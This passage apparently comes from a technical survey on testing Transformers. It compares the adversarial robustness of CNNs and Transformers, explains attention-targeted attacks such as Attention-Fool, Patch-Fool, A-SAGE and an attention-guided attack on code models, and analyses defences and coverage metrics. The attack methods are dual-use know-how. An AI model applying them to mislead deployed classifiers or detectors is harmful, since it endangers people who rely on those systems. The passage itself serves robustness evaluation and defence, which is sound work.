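Liu and colleagues also trained ConvNeXt and Swin, a Transformer that restricts attention to local windows, against L∞ changes of 4/255. Under AutoAttack, Swin was more accurate than ConvNeXt at all three matched sizes: 55.6% against 54.3%, 57.3% against 56.8%, and 62.3% against 60.1%. Each score comes from 1,000 images and has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance.

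Reznik and colleagues confirmed four of Liu and colleagues' scores in 2026, and their account of the training shows how much it matters to match models on size and training. The largest ConvNeXt and Swin models have nearly the same number of parameters and similar training recipes, and their scores differ by 2.2 points. ViT-B beats the convolutional network ResNet-101 by 7.5 points, but it has almost twice as many parameters and trained for longer with stronger augmentation.

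*EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) concluded that adversarially trained Transformers have the advantage over convolutional networks, but it again compared models trained differently. Its ViT-S scored 39.2% under AutoAttack and its ResNet-50 scored 34.9%. Its basic recipe trained convolutional networks for 90 epochs with light augmentation and Transformers for 300 epochs with heavier augmentation. Its base-sized Swin scored 47.4%, about ten points below Liu and colleagues' version of the same architecture at the same perturbation limit. That difference is far larger than any gap between ConvNeXt and Swin at matched size.

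Other recent results favour convolution. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* adversarially fine-tunes 40 pretrained models in six ways on each of six small datasets, with separately tuned settings. A convolutional network came first on every dataset when the whole model was trained for 50 epochs. The models had at most 90 million parameters, so the result may not hold at larger scales. On CIFAR-10, *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that ViT-B/16 scored well below the convolutional networks under every adversarial training method in the study. The paper proposes that the Transformer's noisy gradients misdirect the attack used in training.

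On CIFAR-10, Yan and colleagues found that such scores depend strongly on the optimizer. ViT-B's accuracy under L∞ attack was 12.1% after training with AdamW and 31.0% after training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the traditional choice for convolutional networks. WideResNet's accuracy stayed between 42% and 47% with all three optimizers tested. Bai and colleagues had found the opposite effect of SGD on ImageNet, where it was part of the training recipe that weakened DeiT-S.

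As of late 2026, the evidence doesn't support a general ranking of convolutional networks and Transformers. Modern versions of the two score within about two points of each other on ImageNet when size and training are similar, but convolutional networks lead in the studies with less training data.

A tester studying attention itself may learn more by comparing two Transformers. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares standard attention with a variant that subtracts one set of attention weights from another. The models were trained on the same data. None had adversarial training, which would have changed many of their other features. Attacks generally succeeded at least as often on the variant as on standard attention. This kind of comparison needs a small enough perturbation budget, because models without adversarial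 training can all fall to 0% accuracy, as both of Bai and colleagues' models did at 4/255.

### What a test report must state

*RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard, makes scores comparable by fixing the budgets and running AutoAttack on every model. For tests outside such a benchmark, a reader needs the following information:

- The dataset, the number of inputs and how the tester selected them, including whether inputs that the model already misclassified remain in the test.
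- The norm and its limit, or the size, number and position of the patches. For text, the permitted edits, the maximum number, the similarity thresholds and the results of any human check.
- The accuracy on unaltered inputs, and whether the main result counts flips or errors, with the denominator.
- The attack's loss function, step size, number of steps and restarts, and any adaptation to the model. Bai and colleagues' ReLU version of ResNet-50 kept 38.7% accuracy against 5 steps of PGD, 32.3% against 100 steps and 26.4% against AutoAttack, all at the same limit. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had already faced attacks designed for them.
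- Each model's parameter count, activation function, pretraining data, optimizer, number of epochs and augmentation, and the budget used in any adversarial training.
- Results at several limits. Liu and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-152, one trained at 4/255 and the other at 16/255. The first was ahead at a test limit of 4/255, by 46.7% to 41.0%, and the second was ahead at 8/255.

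## Running gradient attacks that reach the attention weights

An input change can affect an attention head's output through the values or through the attention weights. In trained vision Transformers, standard gradient attacks work mostly through the values, so they can miss failures that require a shift in attention. Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients hide a failure that exists within the perturbation budget.

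### The two terms of the gradient

A head's output for token i is oᵢ = Σₘ aᵢₘvₘ, where aᵢₘ is an attention weight and vₘ is a value vector. For any single input number x, the product rule gives

∂oᵢ/∂x = Σₘ (∂aᵢₘ/∂x) vₘ + Σₘ aᵢₘ (∂vₘ/∂x)

The first sum is the effect through the weights and the second is the effect through the values. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, a paper on a defence discussed below, write out the derivative of a weight in terms of the attention scores s:

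∂aᵢₘ/∂x = aᵢₘ ( ∂sᵢₘ/∂x − Σₗ aᵢₗ ∂sᵢₗ/∂x )

The bracket is the difference between the change in one score and the weighted average change across the row. If one token has nearly all the weight, that average is close to the change in its score, so its bracket is close to zero. For every other token, the factor aᵢₘ in front of the bracket is close to zero. The first sum therefore shrinks.

In the earlier two-token example, with values of 10 and 20, the slope of an attention weight p is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at a score gap of 0 to about 0.0066 at a gap of 5. Suppose that raising x by 1 raises both the gap and the first value by 1. The derivative of the output is then:

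| Score gap | Through the weights | Through the values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| 5 | −0.066 | 0.993 | 0.927 |

PGD uses only the sign of the total, and at a gap of 5 the value term determines that sign. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the output and can change x by up to 8. PGD increases x, which raises the output from about 10.1 to 18.0. Decreasing x by 8 would raise the output to 19.1, because the gap would fall to −3 and most of the weight would move to the second token. PGD does not find this higher output because decreasing x first lowers the output to about 8.4.

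Rounding can remove the first term. In 32-bit arithmetic, exponentials below about 10⁻⁴⁵ round to zero, so a score more than about 104 below the row's maximum gets a weight and a gradient of exactly zero. In 16-bit arithmetic, a difference of about 17 is enough.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, measured the ratio of the weight term to the value term in several trained models. Taking the median over tokens and heads, they found the weight term was typically about 20 times smaller. Over 100 images, the ratio was between 0.03 and 0.08 in the first eight layers of their ViT and DeiT models. It rose to between 0.10 and 0.47 in the last layer, but the gradient for an attack on pixels must also pass back through the early layers.

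A small ratio could mean that the gradients fail to reveal a weakness, but it could also mean that the attention scores barely change with the input, in which case the weights really would be hard to change.

### How one token can capture the attention

To find out when an attacker can redirect attention, Lovisotto and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on random token vectors whose entries had mean μ and variance 1. The query and key matrices were −w and w times the identity matrix, respectively. The attacker could change each entry of the first token by at most ε. They counted the attack as successful if at least 95% of the queries gave the first token a weight of 0.99 or more.

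Subtracting ε from every entry of the first token raises the score between its key and an average query by

w² ε μ √d

where d is the length of a key. Doubling w quadruples this shift, and quadrupling d doubles it. In the experiment, the ε needed for success fell as w, d or the size of μ increased.

If the mean μ is far from zero, the queries form one cluster and the keys another, so moving a key towards the query cluster brings it closer to nearly all the queries. If μ is zero, the two groups overlap, and moving a key closer to some queries takes it further from others.

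The opposite signs of the two matrices make this setting unusually favourable to the attacker, but trained models meet similar conditions. The product of the query and key matrices in the first layer can multiply a vector's length by up to about 0.8 in a randomly initialized ViT-B, 61 in a trained one and 175 in a trained DeiT-B. By the sixth layer, the factors for the trained models fall to about 5 and 29. The learned shift in layer normalization also allows the inputs to attention to have a nonzero mean.

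### Attention-Fool: a loss on the scores before softmax

Lovisotto and colleagues' attack, Attention-Fool, adds a loss that increases when more attention goes to the token under an adversarial patch. It computes this loss as follows:

1. In each head, it divides the queries by their average length and does the same with the keys.
2. It averages the scores between all the queries and the patch token's key.
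3. It combines the heads in each layer, and then the layers, with log Σ exp(·), a smooth version of the maximum. This lets the search concentrate on the heads that are easiest to redirect.
4. It adds the result to cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and runs PGD on the patch's pixels.

A second version uses only the query of the extra token from which the model reads its classification.

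Working with scores avoids the factor p(1 − p). In the two-token example, the derivative of the gap with respect to x is 1 however large the gap is. In a deep model, scores in later layers still depend on earlier softmaxes, so some of the imbalance remains.

The main test used 1,000 ImageNet images and a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in the top left corner, aligned with a single token. The patch covers 0.5% of a 224 by 224 image and 0.17% of a 384 by 384 image, and its pixels could take any colour. Every attack ran for 250 steps. The table gives accuracy in percent and uses the classification-token version of the attention loss. Momentum means each step follows a running average of recent gradients. T and B are the tiny and base model sizes.

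| Model | No attack | PGD | PGD and attention loss | PGD with momentum | Momentum and attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 73.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 13.5 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 86.4 | 31.2 | 13.0 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-T | 69.4 | 19.8 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 36.0 | 33.7 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B, 384 pixels | 82.0 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 41.7 | 40.6 |

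The attention loss exposed many extra failures in ViT-B. It made no useful difference for ViT-T, whose accuracy plain PGD had already reduced to 0.1%. For DeiT-B at 384 pixels, adding it to PGD with momentum changed the result by only 11 images in 1,000. Momentum alone helped more than the attention loss alone on all three DeiT models, and the two helped about equally on the two ViT-B models. Much of the apparent robustness under plain PGD was therefore due to a weak optimizer.

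In some settings the attention loss weakened the attack. With momentum, the version that targets all queries raised DeiT-B's accuracy under attack from 16.8% to 19.3%. With the patch in the centre of the image, the classification-token version raised the accuracy of DeiT-B at 384 pixels from 42.3% to 45.9%. The attention loss also helped little when the attacker aimed for one particular wrong class. On ViT-B with momentum, it raised the success rate of this targeted attack from 42.7% to 43.6%.

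The attack's strength depends heavily on the details of the loss. On ViT-B with momentum, the all-query version reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Without the normalization in step 1, accuracy was 81.6%, barely below the accuracy with no attack. Lovisotto and colleagues suggest this is probably because losses from different heads are then on different scales. Replacing the smooth maximum with an ordinary maximum gave 45.5% accuracy. Applying the loss to only the first layer reduced accuracy to 0.0%, while applying it to only the second reduced it to 39.1%. No single layer worked best across the models.

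### One token's effect on object detection

Lovisotto and colleagues also attacked DETR, a model that finds and labels the objects in an image. DETR passes the image through a convolutional network, divides the feature map into tokens and processes them with a Transformer. Object detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when the model finds more of the objects, locates them more accurately and makes fewer false detections.

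The attack used a 64 by 64 pixel patch covering less than 0.64% of the image and tried to make the model label every object as background. It ran for 1,000 steps on each of 100 images. The attention loss covered only the first encoder layer and a single token. To exclude purely local damage, the scoring ignored any detection box that the patch covered by more than half. The results are mAP in percent:

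| Convolutional part of DETR | No patch | Classification loss | Both losses | Attention loss only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 21.0 | 29.5 |
| ResNet-50, finer grid | 54.3 | 17.7 | 7.3 | 15.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-101, finer grid | 56.7 | 34.7 | 4.2 | 10.2 |

The mAP fell below 3% only for the standard ResNet-101 version. With a 56 by 56 patch, even that model kept 3.3%.

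The patch changes several tokens, because neighbouring units of the convolutional network overlap. Lovisotto and colleagues ran the model on the attacked image with only the target token's key restored to its original state. For ResNet-101, mAP recovered from 2.1% to 48.9% under the combined attack, but only from 31.8% to 33.4% under the attack with the classification loss alone. The combined attack thus depended almost entirely on that key, while the classification-loss attack worked in other ways.

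### Patch-Fool and conflicting gradients

*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) computes its attention loss from the attention weights after softmax. The attack picks the patch that receives the most attention in the fifth layer and changes its pixels without limit. Its total loss is the classification loss plus 0.002 times the sum of the attention weights on that patch over every head and layer.

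The gradients of the two losses can conflict. Suppose the classification loss has the gradient (1, 0), the attention loss has (−2, 1), and the attack weights them equally. Their sum is (−1, 1), so a step along it reduces the classification loss and makes the correct answer more likely. Patch-Fool removes the part of the attention gradient that opposes the classification gradient. This leaves (0, 1), and the new sum is (1, 1), which increases the classification loss. Patch-Fool repeats this for each layer's attention loss and leaves a gradient unchanged if there is no conflict.

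Fu and colleagues tested the effect on DeiT-B with 2,500 ImageNet images. These are the accuracies under attack:

| Loss | One patch | Two patches | Four patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 22.12% | 1.32% | 0.04% |
| Both, simply added | 63.46% | 16.11% | 0.10% |
| Both, with conflicts removed | 18.95% | 1.00% | 0.04% |

Simply adding the attention loss made the one-patch attack much weaker, so the model looked almost three times as robust as it was. When the loss was added properly, it lowered the model's accuracy by about three points. With four patches, the loss made no difference.

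In their own setup, Lovisotto and colleagues found the Patch-Fool loss weaker than the classification loss with momentum. ViT-B kept 17.5% accuracy under the Patch-Fool loss and 3.1% under the classification loss, while DeiT-B kept 52.9% and 16.8%. This fits their argument that losses should act before softmax. However, they fixed the patch's position and replaced Fu and colleagues' optimizer, so the result may understate the full attack's strength.

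Fu and colleagues also compared attention maps before and after an attack. PGD with an L∞ limit of 0.003 barely changed the maps of DeiT-S in the image they show, although the same attack cut the model's accuracy from 79.5% to 11.4%. An ordinary attack can evidently succeed without changing attention much. Patch-Fool changed the maps far more, but it could rewrite a whole patch, whereas the PGD limit was less than one step of an 8-bit colour value.

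The size of the change matters within a single patch too. When Fu and colleagues let each pixel in the patch change by at most 8/255, DeiT-S kept 66.8% accuracy, compared with 6.3% with no limit.

Adversarial training against small pixel changes gave only partial protection. It raised the accuracy of DeiT-Ti, the tiny version, from 0.1% to 41.8% under PGD at 2/255 and from 4.0% to 22.5% under Patch-Fool with one patch. With four patches, the adversarially trained model's accuracy was 0.7%.

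### Attacks from 2026

Attention-Fool and Patch-Fool, both from 2022, concentrate attention on one patch. Zheng, Li and Liu (2026) introduced A-SAGE in *Manipulating the Mind's Eye*. A-SAGE spreads attention out and also falsifies the model's explanation map, which shows the patches that contributed most to a prediction. It uses maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output score back through the network and divides it among the patches.

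The A-SAGE loss has three parts. The first lowers the score and probability of the correct class. The second raises the entropy, −Σ a log₂ a, of each row of attention weights. This entropy is about 0.06 bits when the weights are 0.993 and 0.007, and 1 bit when two weights are equal. The third lowers the relevance of the patches that mattered most in the original image and raises the relevance of the others. Entropy depends on the weights after softmax, so its gradient also shrinks when the gaps between attention scores are large.

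Zheng and colleagues used an L∞ limit of 16/255, large enough that ordinary attacks already succeed with full access to the model. A momentum attack without any attention loss fooled ViT-B on 99.7% of images, and A-SAGE fooled it on 99.8%. A-SAGE did improve transfer, where the attacker computes the change on one model and tries it on another. Its changes computed on CaiT-S, another vision Transformer, fooled ViT-B 79.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for FDAP, the best earlier attack in the study.

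A-SAGE's advantage depends on the model used to compute the changes. When they were computed on ViT-B, A-SAGE did worse than FDAP on all eleven other models and worse than the plain momentum attack on six of them. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because ViT-B's attention is already more diffuse.

An ablation on a variant of DeiT-B measured how much the attention part contributes. A-SAGE's average success rate on eight Transformers was 76.0% with the classification loss alone, 79.9% with the entropy loss added and 83.0% with all three parts. The average matches the paper's individual results only if it includes the starting model, where success was 100%. FDAP averaged about 59.5% on the same eight models, so most of A-SAGE's lead came from its classification loss.

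After the attack, the similarity between the old and new explanation maps was close to zero, on a scale where identical maps score 1. In one example, the model labelled an espresso as eggnog and the map highlighted the white froth. Only examples like this support the claim that the false maps look convincing, but they are enough to show that a sensible-looking map doesn't rule out an attack.

Shifts in attention can also guide tests that have no access to gradients. Weifeng Sun, Naiqi Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-effective adversarial attacks against Code LLM with model attention*, studied language models for code. An attack on such a model rewrites a program without changing what it does and checks whether the model's answer becomes wrong. They found that successful rewrites shifted the model's attention substantially, and that the direction of the shift mattered.

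ADVSEL uses two small models to predict the size and direction of the shift in focus, and it skips unpromising rewrites before querying the tested model. Across five code models, four tasks and three existing attacks, this reduced queries by 35% to 43% and running time by about 21%, while the success rate fell by less than one percentage point. The study measured focus with explanation techniques, so "attention" here means the parts of the code that influence the answer. The results support a more efficient search but provide little evidence about the attention weights themselves.

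### Defences that need an attention-aimed test

Two defences that act directly on attention, SpecFormer and ART, have published results only against general-purpose attacks. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SpecFormer*, add a penalty during training:

λ · [ σ(W^Q)² + σ(W^K)² + σ(W^V)² ]

Here σ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, and the sum runs over all heads and layers. The penalty limits the scale of the query and key matrices, which was one of the three conditions that made attention easier to capture in Lovisotto and colleagues' experiment, so Attention-Fool would be a natural test. Hu and colleagues discuss that attack, but their experiments used FGSM (the fast gradient sign method), PGD, AutoAttack and CW, another general gradient attack.

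Stronger attacks removed most of SpecFormer's benefit. On CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, SpecFormer raised ViT-B's accuracy from 31.9% to 52.9% under two-step PGD, but only from 9.1% to 10.4% under AutoAttack. With adversarial training, it raised ViT-B's accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.3% to 48.8% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 26.1% to 22.8% on CIFAR-100.

An adversarially trained ViT-S with the SpecFormer penalty had 31.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 47.1% under AutoAttack. These scores also look inconsistent, because AutoAttack contains stronger versions of PGD and should normally give the lower accuracy at the same perturbation limit and on the same images.

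ART penalizes the derivative of the attention output. It calculates an upper bound on the effect of each input entry on each output entry, sums the bounds and adds the total to the training loss. In one layer of a model trained on CIFAR-10, this total fell from 833 to 0.04.

The attention weights can have a small derivative because the scores hardly respond to the input, which is real robustness, or because softmax is saturated. When softmax is saturated, the weights barely move under small input changes but can switch abruptly under larger ones. A bound that covers the whole perturbation budget would account for this switch, but one that covers a smaller region might not.

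Bouri and colleagues tested ART against FGSM and two-step PGD on images, and against three word-level attacks, including TextFooler, on text. None of these attacks targets attention. On IMDB film reviews, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler was 10.3% with ordinary training and 85.3% with ART. The text results are stronger evidence than the image results because TextFooler needs no gradients, so masked gradients can't explain the improvement.

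The image results are harder to interpret:

- On CIFAR-100, ART's ViT-S had 25.5% accuracy under FGSM and 26.3% under two-step PGD. The second step made the attack no stronger.
- Bouri and colleagues argue that ART should help less against PGD than against FGSM. On CIFAR-10, however, ViT-S outscored the best competing method by 18.8 points under PGD and only 0.6 points under FGSM.
- The scores for the competing methods are identical to those in the SpecFormer paper, which gives the limit as 2/255. The ART paper gives it as 8/255, so the methods may not have faced the same attack.

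ART also comes with a calculated radius. According to Bouri and colleagues, no change within that radius can alter the prediction. If the radius were valid, it would also cover attacks aimed at attention. But the proof limits only the change in the winning class's score, and a rival class's score can rise at the same time.

### Checks for masked gradients

The following checks help to distinguish a robust model from a failed search:

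- **Separate the two gradient terms.** Compute the gradient once as usual and once with the attention weights held constant. The difference is the contribution of the weights. If it is tiny in most layers, the attack is hardly searching for changes in attention.
- **Add an attention loss, and keep the original attack.** Use the same images, steps, momentum and restarts for both. Try the loss before softmax, with normalized queries and keys, and remove conflicts between the gradients. Count an image as robust only if every version of the attack fails on it, since a badly combined loss can be much weaker than none.
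- **Soften softmax during the search.** Divide the attention scores by a constant while computing the gradient, then test the resulting input on the unmodified model. Dividing by 5 turns a gap of 5 into a gap of 1, which raises the slope with respect to the original gap from 0.0066 to about 0.039.
- **Compare weak and strong attacks.** At a fixed budget, accuracy shouldn't rise when the attack takes more steps or when AutoAttack replaces PGD. If it does, the stronger attack has a fault or the gradients are misleading it.
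- **Enlarge the budget.** When every pixel can take any value, the attacker could replace the whole image with one from another class. An attack that still leaves accuracy well above zero has failed as a search.
- **Try a search without gradients.** If random search finds more failures than PGD, the gradients are probably misleading. The reverse result is not reassuring. Lovisotto and colleagues' random search left ViT-B with 49.8% accuracy and plain PGD left 13.5%, yet adding the attention loss to PGD brought it down to 2.6%.
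- **Restore the attacked key.** Put back the original key of the changed token, as in the DETR experiment, and leave everything else as it is. If the correct prediction returns, the attack worked by redirecting attention.

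## Measuring how much of the attention layers a test suite exercises

Coverage is the share of a model's internal behavior that a whole test suite has reached, whereas a gradient attack searches for one failing input at a time. To compute coverage for a Transformer, a tester has to decide which internal values to count, how much a value must change to count as different, and which data to use as a reference. Researchers have made these choices differently, so a 20% score from one tool may not mean the same thing as a 20% score from another.

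### Criteria beyond basic neuron coverage

Basic neuron coverage records only whether each neuron has exceeded a threshold. *DeepGauge* (2018) introduced k-multisection coverage, which is finer. The tester runs the training data through the model to find each neuron's lowest and highest output, then splits the range between them into k equal bins. A test covers a bin if it puts the neuron's output there. The score is

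KMNC(T) = covered bins / (k × number of neurons)

If a neuron's outputs ranged from −1 to 3 in training and k is 4, each bin is 1 wide. Three tests with outputs of 0.2, 0.7 and 2.5 cover two of the four bins.

Boundary coverage is the share of regions outside the neurons' training ranges that a test suite reaches. Each neuron has two such regions, one below its lowest output on the training data and one above its highest.

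This score depends heavily on how much reference data the tester uses. Suppose a tester takes n reference texts and one new text from the same source. The new text is as likely as any other to produce a neuron's highest or lowest value, so its chance of falling outside the neuron's reference range is 2/(n + 1). With 1,000 reference texts and 64,512 neurons, an ordinary new text puts about 129 neurons outside their ranges. If the suite is as large as the reference set, the expected score is 50% even if no test is unusual. In the classification tests by Ren and colleagues, unaltered suites of 5,000 texts scored 45% to 50%. Readers need to know the size of the reference set to interpret such a figure.

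Covariance-based coverage, known as NLC, has no bins. It measures how widely the neurons in a layer vary across the suite and how strongly they vary together:

NLC(T) = Σ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

The score sums over every pair of neurons in the same layer, including each neuron paired with itself, and then over the layers. It has no upper limit, so it isn't a percentage. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two tests give outputs of (0, 0) and (2, 4). The variances are 1 and 4 and the covariance is 2, so the score is 1 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 9. Adding a third test with outputs of (1, 2) lowers the score to 6, because those outputs are the average of the other two.

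A variant called NLC+ avoids such drops by keeping a test only if it makes the covariance matrix larger, but its score depends on the order of the tests. If one neuron's outputs are 0, 1 and 2, in that order, NLC+ keeps all three tests and the variance is 0.67. If the order is 0, 2, 1, it rejects the last test and the variance is 1.

Causality-aware coverage treats the network as a graph in which neurons are nodes and connections between adjacent layers are edges. To check an edge from neuron x to neuron y, Ren and colleagues weaken y's other inputs, each in proportion to how strongly it varies with x. They then recalculate y and test whether x and y are still statistically dependent. The score is the share of edges that this procedure recovers. Guo and colleagues instead describe the criterion as a comparison with a reference graph to find which causal edges the tests can falsify. In both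 descriptions, the connections are fixed, whereas an attention head changes the strength of the connections between tokens with every input.

Ren and colleagues give formulas for the memory and running time of each criterion. For BERT, with the 64,512 neurons in their definition, the formulas imply these costs:

| Criterion | Numbers to store | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection, 10 bins | 0.77 million | Running the model on the reference data |
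| Boundary | 0.19 million | Running the model on the reference data |
| NLC | 134 million | 67 million products per test |
| Causality-aware, on one block's attention output and two feedforward layers | 10.6 million, plus the graph | A statistical test for each of 4.7 million connections |

For large language models, the reference data is the main obstacle. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) ruled out k-multisection and boundary coverage because finding every neuron's range over all the training data would take too long. Storing the internal states for 8,000 queries, which they estimate to be 0.0002% of the training data, took 5.2 terabytes. A tester who needs only the ranges can keep a running minimum and maximum, but still has to run the model on every text. They also ruled out causality-aware coverage, which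 takes hundreds of times as long to run as basic neuron coverage.

### What counts as a neuron

A neuron in a Transformer produces one output per token. The tester has to decide whether to treat these outputs as separate units, combine them or pick one, and whether to count attention weights as units.

Sekhon and colleagues' Mask Neuron Coverage (MNCOVER) separately bins each entry of each token's vector at every layer, and each attention weight for every pair of positions in every head. It measures attention weights directly, but because its bins are tied to positions rather than words, just shifting a phrase can cover new ones. MNCOVER also counts the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, although that weight hardly affects the output.

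Ren and colleagues count four sets of outputs in each block: the joined outputs of the attention heads, the result after the output projection, and the intermediate and final outputs of the feedforward network. They exclude queries, keys and values because they regard these as intermediate steps in computing attention rather than independent units. They then average each neuron's output over all the tokens.

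Averaging a head's output over tokens hides which token attended to which. The average output over n tokens is Σⱼ āⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the value vector of token j and āⱼ is the average weight that token j receives. Suppose every token in one head attends only to itself, while every token in another attends only to the next one, with the last attending to the first. Every token receives an average weight of 1/n in both heads, so if the heads have the same value vectors, their average outputs are identical. Coverage in later layers may still reveal the difference, because the feedforward network processes each token before the averaging.

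To compare criteria, Zhou and colleagues use the attention and feedforward outputs at the last token of the prompt. In a separate experiment, they also measure coverage at the tokens the model then generates. In a decoder-only model, the last token of the prompt is the only prompt token that can attend to the whole prompt. Using only this token keeps the number of units fixed and avoids averaging, but the score omits anything that happens at earlier tokens and doesn't affect the last one. The scale of the outputs differs greatly between models. For basic neuron coverage, Zhou and colleagues set thresholds of 0.1, 0.25, 0.75 and 50 for the four models they tested.

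### A small case with one head and two sentences

Suppose a head processes sentences of three tokens, so it has nine attention weights. Each weight ranged from 0 to 1 in training, and the tester divides that range into ten bins, which makes 90 bins in total. Two invented sentences produce these weights:

| Row of weights | Sentence A | Sentence B | New bins from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.72, 0.17, 0.11 | 0.75, 0.14, 0.11 | 0 |
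| Token 2 | 0.25, 0.63, 0.12 | 0.22, 0.41, 0.37 | 2 |
| Token 3 | 0.08, 0.34, 0.58 | 0.05, 0.61, 0.34 | 2 |

Sentence A covers one bin for each weight, or 9 of 90 bins (10%). In sentence B, the weights in the first row fall in the same bins as before. In the second row, the second weight moves from the 0.6–0.7 bin to 0.4–0.5, and the third moves from 0.1–0.2 to 0.3–0.4. Two weights in the third row also fall in new bins. Together, the two sentences cover 13 of 90 bins (14.4%).

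Averaging the head's outputs across tokens, as Ren and colleagues do, gives a different result. Suppose the tokens' values are 10, 20 and 30 in both sentences. The head's three outputs are 13.9, 18.7 and 25.0 for sentence A, which average 19.2, and 13.6, 21.5 and 22.9 for sentence B, which average 19.3. If the average ranged from 10 to 30 in training, each of ten bins is 2 wide, and both averages fall in the bin from 18 to 20. Sentence B adds no coverage for this unit because the second and third tokens' shifts in attention nearly cancel out.

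Binning each weight separately can also hide new behavior. A third sentence might combine the first and third attention rows of sentence A with the second row of sentence B. It would cover no new bins, even though neither earlier sentence produced that combination.

Covering all 90 bins would take at least 14 sentences. To fill the nine bins above the lowest, a single weight has to reach 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 in different sentences, for a total of at least 4.5. Each row's three weights therefore need a total of at least 13.5, but they sum to only 1 in each sentence. For 128 tokens, the minimum is 576 texts. If ordinary neurons can vary independently, ten tests could in principle fill all ten bins of every neuron.

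### MNCOVER's word and word-pair masks

Sekhon and colleagues first define an unmasked score:

COVER = (W + λA) / (W_all + λA_all)

W is the number of covered bins for token-vector entries, and A is the number for attention weights. W_all and A_all are the corresponding totals, and λ sets the relative importance of attention. With λ = 1 and room for 128 tokens, attention weights make up about 65% of BERT's units. A suite of only 20-token texts can't score above about 7%, because it leaves the remaining positions unused.

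MNCOVER restricts the count to words and word pairs that matter to the model's predictions. It uses a word mask, with a 0 or 1 for each word in the vocabulary, and a pair mask, with a 0 or 1 for each pair of words. A covered bin for a token-vector entry counts only if the word at that position has a 1 in the word mask, and a covered bin for an attention weight counts only if the pair has a 1 in the pair mask. The published formula applies the masks to the covered bins but not to the totals, so if the masks exclude anything that appears in the tests, MNCOVER is lower than COVER and may never reach 100%.

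To learn the masks, Sekhon and colleagues freeze the model and insert an extra layer between its word embeddings (the initial word vectors) and the rest of the network. For each training text, this layer works as follows:

1. It decides at random whether each pair of words interacts, using a learned probability for that pair.
2. It averages the embeddings of the words that interact with word i, multiplies the average by a learned matrix and applies ReLU. It adds the result to word i's own embedding.
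3. It keeps or erases each word at random, again with a learned probability. An erased word's vector becomes zero.
4. It passes the resulting vectors to the frozen model, which makes a new prediction.

The main term in the training loss penalizes differences between the new prediction and the model's original one. Another term penalizes the number of interacting pairs, and two more pull the probabilities towards 0.5. Random on-off choices normally block gradients, so training replaces them with a smooth approximation called Gumbel-softmax.

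With the extra layer in place, the models kept 97.4% to 99.8% of their original predictions, so the masks preserve most of the information the models use for ordinary predictions. But a mask may exclude words that rarely affect those predictions and can still trigger a failure, such as the names and places that CheckList's invariance tests change. The masks also become less precise in later layers, because they select positions by the original words, and by the last layer each position's vector contains information from many other words.

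MNCOVER can shorten a test suite by going through the tests one at a time and discarding any that don't raise coverage by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of zero, it keeps any test that covers at least one new bin. In the small case above, it would keep sentence B and discard the third sentence. The result depends on the order of the tests, because the earliest ones nearly always cover new bins.

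### Experiments on BERT and RoBERTa

Sekhon and colleagues used CheckList to generate tests for sentiment classifiers trained on SST-2, a set of film reviews. They used 23 types of test, such as adding typos or changing names, and generated an initial suite of 1,500 tests for each type. They filtered each suite at ten coverage thresholds and compared the failure rates before and after. They also tested BERT on question pairs from Quora, using nine types of test and 200 samples.

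In this table, the changes in failure rate are in percentage points:

| Model and task | Reduction in suite size with masks | Best of ten thresholds, without masks | Best of ten, with masks | Average of ten, without masks | Average of ten, with masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 63.57% | +13.51 | +13.78 | +1.10 | +1.55 |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 62.95% | +6.68 | +7.29 | −1.10 | −1.85 |
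| BERT, question pairs | 88.86% | +5.96 | +6.15 | −0.96 | −0.33 |

The paper's headline improvements of 13.78 and 7.29 points come from choosing the best threshold for each type of test after seeing the failure rates. A tester who has to pick a threshold in advance should expect a change closer to the average, which is slightly positive for BERT and negative for RoBERTa on film reviews.

Taking the best of ten results can produce a large gain by chance. Suppose 10% of the tests in a large suite fail, and a tester draws ten random sets of 20 tests from it. The set with the most failures will have a failure rate of about 21% on average, which is 11 points higher than the full suite's, even though the tester never measured coverage. Sekhon and colleagues compare their filtered suites with the full suites but not with random suites of the same size, so their experiment doesn't distinguish this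 effect from a benefit of coverage.

The choice of threshold can greatly affect the failure rate. Of the tests that change names, BERT failed 5.14% before filtering, 100% at the best threshold and 16.86% on average across the ten thresholds. If only one threshold gave 100%, the other nine averaged about 7.6%. The paper gives a single size reduction for each type of test, so it doesn't show how many tests remained when the failure rate reached 100%.

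The average gain for BERT depends on three of the 23 types of test: changing names, adding negative phrases, and sentences of the form "I used to think this, but now I think that". These three had average gains of 11.7 to 16.9 points, while the other 20 had an average change of −0.3 points. For RoBERTa, the average failure rate fell for 16 of the 23 types.

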